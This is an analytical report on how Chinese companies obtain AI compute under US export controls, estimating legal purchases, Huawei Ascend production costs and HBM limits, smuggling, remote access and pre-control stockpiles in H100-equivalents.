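# Costly domestic chips, smuggling, rented foreign cloud and stockpiles as routes to AI compute under export controls

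## What are the routes to AI compute, and how can they be measured?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. The United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have continued to acquire computing power ("compute"). They buy weaker chips from Chinese makers, smuggle restricted ones into the country, rent them in data centers abroad, and keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect. Nobody publishes a full count of the compute acquired through any of these routes, so analysts estimate it. Their totals for China differ by more than a factor of two, partly because some count the chips that Chinese companies own and others count the chips they can use.

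An accelerator has one or more dies (pieces of patterned silicon cut from a wafer) that do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them store the model's numbers and feed them to the dies. The H100 has one compute die and five memory stacks. Its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

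That is still far too slow for one chip to train a large model. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would take a single H100 nearly 600 years at full speed. Developers therefore split the work across thousands of chips connected by fast links. In June 2025 Colossus, the fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (the same die with more and faster memory) and 30,000 chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Running a finished model, called inference, takes little computation per request, but a popular service handles so many requests that it also fills whole data centers.

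A government under export controls wants compute for much the same reasons that the other side wants to withhold it. More chips allow stronger models, more AI companies, and more copies of a model running at once, possibly on AI research itself. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) traces China's interest in compute back to 2017, when a national plan named hardware as a weak point in the country's bid to dominate AI by 2030. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's client note, describes the US controls as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute behind military and civilian frontier AI.

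### Four routes and a baseline

The baseline is legal import, where the buyer pays close to the world price and gets a chip that its maker will support. Each of the other four routes lacks at least one of these advantages.

Domestic production covers chips that Chinese firms design and mostly make in China. The category is not clear-cut, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made many of the dies in Huawei's Ascend chips for front companies, a practice known as proxy fabrication, and counts of "Chinese" chips usually include them. Smuggling means moving restricted chips into China in breach of export controls, and diversion is the point where they leave the legal supply chain. Remote access means a Chinese company uses chips in a foreign data center over a network, without owning or importing them. The provider may be a large cloud company or a neocloud, a firm whose main business is renting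 out AI chips.

Stockpiles are chips that were imported legally before export controls covered them. An H800 that a Chinese company bought in the summer of 2023 was an ordinary purchase then, and became part of a stockpile when the US tightened its controls that October. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), the most detailed public count, therefore has no separate line for stockpiles. It adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic chips and remote access. Adding stockpiles to that total would count the same chips twice.

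### Converting chips into one unit

Chips differ too much in speed for a count of units to mean anything. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines it by the peak number of 8-bit operations:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

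US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced TPP in its October 2023 rule.

The H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Dividing 296 by the H100's 1,979 gives 0.15 H100e, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so by either measure it takes about 6.7 H20s to match one H100. TPP thresholds in regulations can also be converted to numbers of chips. For example, the remote-access rule of November 2026 starts to apply at 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

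H100e and TPP give the same comparison between chips as long as a chip's speed doubles whenever the numbers it processes get half as long, which held for most chips until recently. It doesn't hold for Nvidia's GB300, which IFP lists at 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. The GB300 therefore equals 2.5 H100s when measured in H100e, and 3.8 when measured in TPP using the 4-bit figure. IFP considers the TPP comparison misleading because, as of December 2025, it knew of no frontier lab that used the extra 4-bit speed to train models.

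A compute figure is even harder to interpret when it omits the bit length. A comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (10^15 operations a second) at the end of 2025. The figure is quoted without a bit length. It is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

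### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures arithmetic speed. The H20 has low arithmetic speed but very fast memory, so how well H100e reflects its usefulness depends on the task. Training is limited mostly by arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed also limits prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In the second stage, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and must read the model's parameters from memory for each one, so memory speed matters more.

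For example, a model of 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Generating a token for a single user requires reading the whole model from memory, so an H100, which moves about 3,300 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 47 tokens a second for that user. At about two operations per parameter, those tokens require 6.6 trillion operations a second, which is a third of one percent of an H100's capacity and about 2% of an H20's. Serving many users together raises these shares, because each pass through memory then yields a token for every user, but memory generally remains the bottleneck in decode.

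ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, but counts it as 0.15 of an H100. That figure is about right for training but much too low for estimating how many users China's chips can serve. No single number would correct it, because the right value varies with the model and the number of users.

The unit also leaves out the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed these links on the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule, but the H800 still counts as a full H100. Chip specifications don't capture reliability or software either. ChinaTalk's conversion counts an Ascend 910C as 0.77 H100e, but the chip performed at about 60% of an H100 in tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which Blablová and Rahman cite.

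### Stocks and flows, owners and users

A stock is what a country holds on a given date, and a flow is what it gains over a period. A data table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists Nvidia sales of about 29,000 A800s and 7,400 H800s, both chips for China, in the first quarter of 2023, a flow of about 16,600 H100e. By October 2023, when the export rules began to cover both chips, such flows had built up a stock of about 155,000 H100e. In principle, stocks also shrink as chips fail, but neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts failed chips. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because sales have grown so fast that most chips are new.

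An estimate of the flow of new compute in one year can't be substituted for an estimate of the total stock. IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026, if nobody exported or smuggled any to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These estimates do not contradict each other, because IFP's covers one year of chip production and Epoch's covers chips accumulated over several years.

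Epoch's 5% also measures only ownership. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's, and the April 2026 figure excluded smuggled chips as well. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users could access 2.8 million H100e by any means, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which is 14% of Epoch's world total of 20 million.

These definitions account for most of the gap between 5% and 14%. Smuggled and rented chips make up a little over half of ChinaTalk's total. Without them and the chips from smaller Chinese makers, which Epoch did not count, about 1.16 million H100e remain, or just under 6% of the world total. The similarity to Epoch's 5% is only limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips largely from Epoch. Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on April 30, 2026, so its later shares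 for China are not comparable with the 5%.

A total that combines owned and rented compute doesn't show how much of it could be cut off. Chips in a Chinese data center will keep working whatever the US government decides next, while rented capacity lasts only until the contract ends or the provider is legally barred from honoring it.

### US chip controls since 2022

- October 2022: BIS restricts chips that combine high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, among them the A100.
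- October 2023: BIS drops the link-speed test and adds one for performance density, which National Law Review sets out; the A800 and H800 become restricted.
- April 2025: The Commerce Department requires a license for the H20, and Chinese orders freeze.
- July 2025: Nvidia announces that the government will license H20 sales again.
- January 2026: BIS begins to review H200 exports to China case by case, where it had presumed denial, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026).
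- November 2026: BIS requires licenses for chips in data centers anywhere that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as closing a way around the existing restrictions.

### What China has bought legally

Nvidia met the first two rules with new chips that stayed just inside the limits, and its legal sales to China followed the openings. ChinaTalk gives these totals as of April 2026, rounded here:

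| Chip | Maker | Period of legal sale | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,400 |
| MI250X | AMD | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,200 |
| H800 | Nvidia | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,400 |
| H20 | Nvidia | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 |
| MI308X | AMD | From 2024, counted to April 2026 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

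The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, from nearly two million chips. Three quarters of the chips are H20s, which supply just under half of the H100e, so the total understates what these chips can do in inference.

These volumes are the most reliable for any of the routes, because the sellers are public companies that report revenue. The method is to split Nvidia's AI chip revenue among its models, using the company's comments to investors, and divide each model's share by an estimated price. IFP used a version of this method for the H20. It added an analyst estimate of 1 million units for 2024 to the units implied by $5.25 billion of 2025 sales at $11,500 each. The total is 1.46 million, within 3% of ChinaTalk's number. The A100 figure is the least reliable, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and China's share of it is partly a guess.

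The MI308X line looks too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20, but each one is counted as 0.66 H100e, more than four times as much as an H20. Using the H20's rate would lower the total by about 17,000 H100e, or less than 4%, which is well within the stated range.

The table ends before Nvidia shipped its first licensed H200s to China, which it had done by August 2026. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), an item on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put them at under 1% of data-center revenue for the quarter, or less than $890 million. It also cites unnamed sources who said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the next quarter, which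 ended on October 25. Nvidia then halted the shipments, and Kress did not explain why.

Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s sold for $22,000 to $30,000 on average in 2025, and at those prices $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 chips. The total in H100e is the same, because an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. That single quarter's licensed sales equaled about a fifth of the total ChinaTalk had counted since 2020. Adding the smaller sales from the previous quarter brings China's legal purchases to between 540,000 and 610,000 H100e, if ChinaTalk's central estimate is right and Chinese buyers paid roughly what others did.

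## What does a domestically made AI chip cost, and how many can China make?

Huawei's Ascend 910C probably costs between $4,000 and $12,000 to make, depending mostly on the price of its memory. Memory also limits how many AI chips China can produce. Chinese foundries could make compute dies for several million chips a year, but Chinese memory makers can supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only a few hundred thousand. Huawei has made up part of the difference with foreign HBM and part with slower memory.

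### Printing fine lines with older machines

A chip factory prints each layer of a chip by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (nm). Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading foundry, uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A single DUV exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart. The lines in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32 nm apart, so SMIC has to build up a fine layer in several steps, which is called multi-patterning.

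Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and worked out how SMIC made the chip's fins, the thin ridges that carry current through the transistors. SMIC apparently prints lines 128 nm apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two walls of film for every line, 64 nm apart. Repeating this on the walls reduces the spacing to 32 nm. SMIC then uses further masks to cut away the parts the design doesn't need.

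Every extra step takes machine time, so a factory finishes fewer wafers with the same equipment. Each added mask must also align with the previous ones to within a few nanometers, and errors ruin dies. SMIC's N+3 process fits slightly more transistors per square millimeter than TSMC's N6 (113 million against 108 million), but its finest wiring needs quadruple patterning, while N6 needs only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process could fit about 20% more transistors per square millimeter but would need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer.

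The alternatives are some years away. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes China's own EUV machines as partial prototypes, probably far from reliable. Huawei also plans to stack compute dies, which would increase density without finer lines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this in an Ascend chip before 2030.

### Yields and wafer prices

Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random over the wafer, then

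yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 mm² would yield only 12% on an AI die of 800 mm².

The 910C's two compute dies measure about 666 mm² each. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, by Tsai and Li, cites a Financial Times report that the chip's yield had risen to nearly 40% in early 2025, a level at which Huawei's production line made its first profit. Huawei was aiming for 60%. The hardware site Wccftech reported that the bank Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30% for 2025. *The Fab visualizations*, a less reliable source, gives 40% to 50% for the most stable part of SMIC's 7nm production by mid-2024. None of these figures is official or dates from 2026.

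The same source puts the yield of TSMC's first 7nm process above 70% within about a year of volume production. That process didn't use EUV either, so multi-patterning can't be the only reason for SMIC's low yields. SMIC also has less experience with 7nm production and restricted access to equipment.

TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relays industry claims that SMIC's 5nm-class wafers cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many working dies. If so, each working die would cost up to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's. Sources disagree on whether SMIC's N+3 process counts as 5nm, and Ahmad and Wagner class it as third-generation 7nm.

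SMIC does not publish its price for a 7nm-class wafer, but Huawei's illicit purchase of TSMC wafers allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei spent roughly $500 million on TSMC's 7nm wafers through a front company, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.9 million dies from TSMC. At about 80 dies per wafer, that is at least 36,000 wafers, at no more than $13,800 each. *The Fab visualizations* puts SMIC's premium over TSMC at 40% to 50%, so a SMIC wafer would cost up to about $20,000.

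SMIC has since raised its prices. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%* reports one increase, and James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reported another in August 2026, after a quarter in which SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity. Its costs are also high. SMIC's gross margin fell from 22.6% to 19.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. The company mainly blamed depreciation of new equipment, while the Chinese outlet Sina blamed low 7nm yields, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) judged that China's advanced logic factories would not be viable without subsidies, so even a known wafer price might be below the true cost.

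### The cost of an Ascend 910C

A finished 910C contains two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. Its production cost is

cost = (2 × wafer cost ÷ good dies per wafer + 8 × cost of an HBM stack + packaging) ÷ packaging yield

The last division is needed because the good dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost too. If 70% of packages work, each working chip costs as much as 1.43 packages.

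With 80 dies on a wafer, yields of 35%, 40% and 65% give 28, 32 and 52 good dies. Epoch AI uses $15 per gigabyte as a very conservative price for smuggled HBM. At that price, a 16-gigabyte stack costs $240 and all eight cost $1,920. The packaging cost of $500 is an assumption, but an error of $200 would change the result by less than $300. The highest wafer cost in the table, $30,000, is what TSMC charges for its far more advanced 2nm wafers, according to PhoneArena.

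| Wafer cost | 35% die yield | 40% die yield | 65% die yield | 40% die yield, HBM at triple the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,480 | $4,350 | $4,010 | $9,840 |
| $20,000 | $5,500 | $5,240 | $4,560 | $10,730 |
| $30,000 | $6,520 | $6,140 | $5,110 | $11,620 |

At a 40% yield, tripling the wafer cost from $10,000 to $30,000 adds about $1,800 to a chip's cost. Tripling the price of memory adds almost $5,500. The last column is probably more realistic for a chip built today. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM on the gray market at several times the price paid elsewhere.

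Low die yield matters less than news coverage suggests. With $20,000 wafers and cheap memory, raising the die yield from 40% to 65% saves about $690 per chip. Raising the packaging yield from 70% to 80% saves about $660, or twice that with expensive memory. The TSMC dies cost Huawei about $170 each, while a SMIC die costs $625 at a 40% yield. Switching to SMIC adds about $1,300 to the cost of a finished 910C.

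The formula leaves out the circuit board, chip design, software and the cost of running the business. At a yield of 20% and with cheap memory, it gives a cost of about $7,000, half of what a 910C board sold for at the start of 2026. Yet Huawei's line reportedly made no profit until its yield approached 40%, so the omitted costs must be substantial.

Customers pay considerably more than the production cost, and prices rose during 2026. The table uses the lowest prices that Reuters' sources gave in September, converted at the exchange rate in the same article. The price per H100e is based on 0.77 H100e for each 910C, from ChinaTalk, and 0.51 for each 950-series chip, calculated from Epoch AI's performance figure.

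| Chip | Price in September 2026 | Earlier price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C board | 110,000 yuan ($16,400) | 90,000 yuan in January | $21,300 |
| Ascend 950PR card | 80,000 yuan ($11,900) | 60,000 yuan in January | $23,600 |
| Ascend 950DT card | 250,000 yuan ($37,300) | 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July | $73,700 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute dies but different memory. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and costs three times as much. That price gap probably reflects the current value of fast memory in China better than the formula's $15 per gigabyte.

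### Enough dies, too little memory

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had earlier estimated nearly 50,000 for 2025. At 60,000 a month, a year's wafers would hold 57.6 million 910C-sized dies, of which 23 million would work at a 40% yield.

SMIC won't use all of its capacity for AI chips, because phone processors are smaller and more profitable. Grunewald's 2026 production model also starts from 60,000 wafers a month but gives about 9.4 million AI dies, equivalent to using two fifths of the capacity at a 40% yield. That would still be enough for 4.7 million 910C packages, of which 3.3 million would work at a packaging yield of 70%.

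That many chips would need almost 38 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Grunewald's model, about 7 million are available, enough for 875,000 packages. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese factories to make only 2 million in 2026, enough for 250,000 packages, or 175,000 working chips if 30% of packages fail.

For Chinese production alone, other evidence supports the lower number. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of the 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT in 2026. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of the HBM made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all of the HBM made by the much smaller XMC. If a fifth of packages fail, this implies a total Chinese output of about 37 million gigabytes. Two million 16-gigabyte stacks hold 32 million gigabytes, so the two estimates are close, although Epoch relied partly on SemiAnalysis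 for CXMT's capacity.

Even these estimates may be too high for 2026. An HBM stack consists of several memory dies connected by vertical wires, and one bad die or connection can spoil it. CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type, by August, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. At the end of October, only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at the market leader SK Hynix, and CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, according to Reuters reporting cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa 2026). Reuters' sources also said that the memory performed more like the older HBM3. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without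 disclosing who made it.

Low yields also make Chinese HBM expensive. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. Domestic HBM may therefore not be much cheaper than gray-market HBM at first.

Even if China has enough wafers overall, smaller chipmakers could still go without, because 15 companies are competing for SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this limit a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. The Chinese government also seems to want more capacity. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to a competitor, Hua Hong.

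Huawei has adapted its chips to both shortages. The 950PR probably uses a kind of LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei intends it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. The 950 series also has smaller compute dies, about 400 mm² each. At the defect rate implied by a 40% yield on SMIC's 910C dies, about 58% of the smaller dies would work. A wafer would then provide enough working dies for 41 chips instead of 16. Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer would still provide about 70% more H100e.

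### How many chips China has made

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are close together. Epoch AI puts it at 800,000 Ascend chips, Patel and colleagues at 805,000, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* at 812,000. Mizuho estimated at least 700,000. Patel and colleagues reject a figure of 200,000 that had also circulated.

No full-year count exists for 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported as Huawei's expectation. Epoch built its estimate from the memory available for each model:

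| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These chips come to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. Chips with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 H100e of that total. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, and the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic given how late CXMT started. Epoch estimates that Huawei could produce around 1 million H100e a year by 2028 with only Chinese HBM.

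Other companies make far fewer chips. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives 142,000 for Cambricon. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that both companies were likely to expand their share of that market. Cambricon hoped to sell more than 500,000 of its current flagship chip, but its third-quarter sales then fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened. A source told Reuters that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips.

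ChinaTalk's cumulative count, published in April 2026, covers these makers:

| Maker | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 |
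| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

The total is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of it. The numbers for several small makers stop in mid-2025, so they are somewhat low. But the Huawei figures include chips with foreign dies and memory, so the total exceeds what Chinese factories could have made on their own. If Epoch's forecast for 2026 is right, Huawei will add almost as much compute that year as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese makers together.

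### Training on Chinese chips

Peak speed is a poor guide to what a chip achieves in training, because the chips in a cluster sit idle whenever the network or software can't keep up. The companies that train the largest models have been helping to correct Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

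The reported failure concerned R2, and less is known about V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026. DeepSeek optimized V4 to run on Ascends, and Reuters later reported that it had used them for part of the training. Cunningham points out that this could mean post-training, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, which resembles inference and puts less load on the network. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence V4 was pretrained on them.

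The best evidence of large-scale pretraining on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a delivery company that says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Training took about 10^25 operations by the usual rule of thumb, counting only the parameters in use.

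Meituan did not name the chip but said each one had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 series and suggests the older Ascend 910B. Fifty thousand 910Bs have the combined peak speed of about 17,000 H100s. Cunningham estimates that they would need about 33 days, assuming they reach 30% of peak speed while running and lose some time to failures. The 30% comes from Huawei's own result on about 6,000 Ascends.

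Meituan says the training run finished without having to return to an earlier saved state, but it hasn't published the duration, the failure rate or the share of peak speed achieved. Its account is plausible, and if it is accurate, Chinese chips can train a large model, though how efficiently is unknown. LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

Cunningham also compares Ascends with Nvidia's GB300. One GB300 equals about five 950DTs by peak 8-bit speed, but only about three in inference, where memory speed matters more, and eight to ten in training. The inference and training figures come from a model of the two systems, not measurements. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, a 950DT would be worth about 0.8 H100e in inference and 0.3 in training, compared with 0.51 by peak speed.

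Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model that takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations would last 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on as many GB300s. The Ascend estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days, mostly because nobody outside the companies knows how often large Ascend clusters fail. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but hasn't said how many there were before.

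A developer can't easily get around these limits by combining chips from different makers, because the chips use different software, networks and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. The smaller makers' chips are more useful for inference and experiments, because these jobs can run separately. CEIAS finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training.

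Power use depends heavily on the chip's generation. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's 384-chip systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the network. For 910Cs, that is almost 1.9 kilowatts per H100e. The 950DT should use about as much energy per generated token as a GB300 and a third as much as a 910C. High consumption raises operating costs but is unlikely to limit how many chips China can run. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the country had no trouble securing power or data center capacity.

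## What have stockpiles added, and how long do they last?

Huawei built its AI chips in 2024 and 2025 largely from stockpiled foreign parts. It had illicitly obtained more than 2.9 million compute dies from TSMC, and it had most of the roughly 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US controls on memory took effect. The memory stock was probably enough for Huawei chips totalling about 785,000 H100e, and it probably ran out, or nearly did, during 2026. Counts of Chinese-made chips already include this compute.

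### What a buyer can store, and how it ages

A company that expects a new export rule can store finished chips, compute dies, HBM or chipmaking tools. Finished chips are the simplest to store because they keep working for years, but they quickly lose value relative to newer chips. The A800s and H800s that China bought before October 2023 amount to about 155,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, enough to match that stock about every two and a half days.

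Older chips can still do less demanding work. In 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Chinese developers would probably pretrain models on H800s, post-train them on H20s, and serve users on H20s and Ascends.

A compute die is useless until a packaging company joins it to memory, so the scarcer part limits how many chips a stock of parts can produce:

working chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

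The memory must also be of a type that the chip can use. Making chips doesn't use up the tools, so a stored tool can produce wafers for years if its owner can get spare parts and service.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei is on the US Entity List, so TSMC may not make AI chips for it, and Huawei had them made through other companies instead. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had obtained thousands of TSMC wafers through the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, the chip designer Sophgo, and other established Chinese design firms.

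At the time, they thought the volume was small compared with SMIC's production of Ascend dies. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues had counted more than 2.9 million dies, and they judged that Huawei would have produced much less in 2024 and 2025 without those dies.

Shipment estimates support the later view. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so if a fifth of packages failed, these chips used about 2.5 million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered both years on their own. But Huawei also used SMIC dies, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about June 2026.

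Epoch AI cites a teardown of a Huawei 910C that found TSMC dies beside memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The teardown shows where one chip's parts came from, but not what share of all 910Cs had such parts. Running out of TSMC dies probably had little effect on output, because by then SMIC could make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

### Thirteen million memory stacks

On December 2, 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. That is about 240,000 stacks a day, enough for 30,000 Ascend 910Cs a day. Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks in all, and other suppliers and channels brought the total to 13 million.

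Samsung had largely failed to sell its high-bandwidth memory to Western makers of AI chips, which made Chinese customers attractive. Those customers passed the memory on to Huawei. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* describes Samsung as the main source of Huawei's stock and SK Hynix as a smaller one. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, so its memory presumably arrived through other companies.

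The figure of 13 million comes from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI starts its own calculations from the same number, so they don't test it.

### When did the memory run out?

At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei could not make that many, because other Chinese chip designers probably got some of the memory and some packages fail. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stock and that 80% of packages work. Its assumptions give this run-down:

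| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese purchases before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 working 910Bs, late 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 working 910Cs, late 2024 and 2025 | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million HBM stacks would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. If Huawei kept making about 610,000 chips a year, the stacks would last until mid-June 2026. Epoch also assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stock for another 150,000 chips, which would extend production to mid-September.

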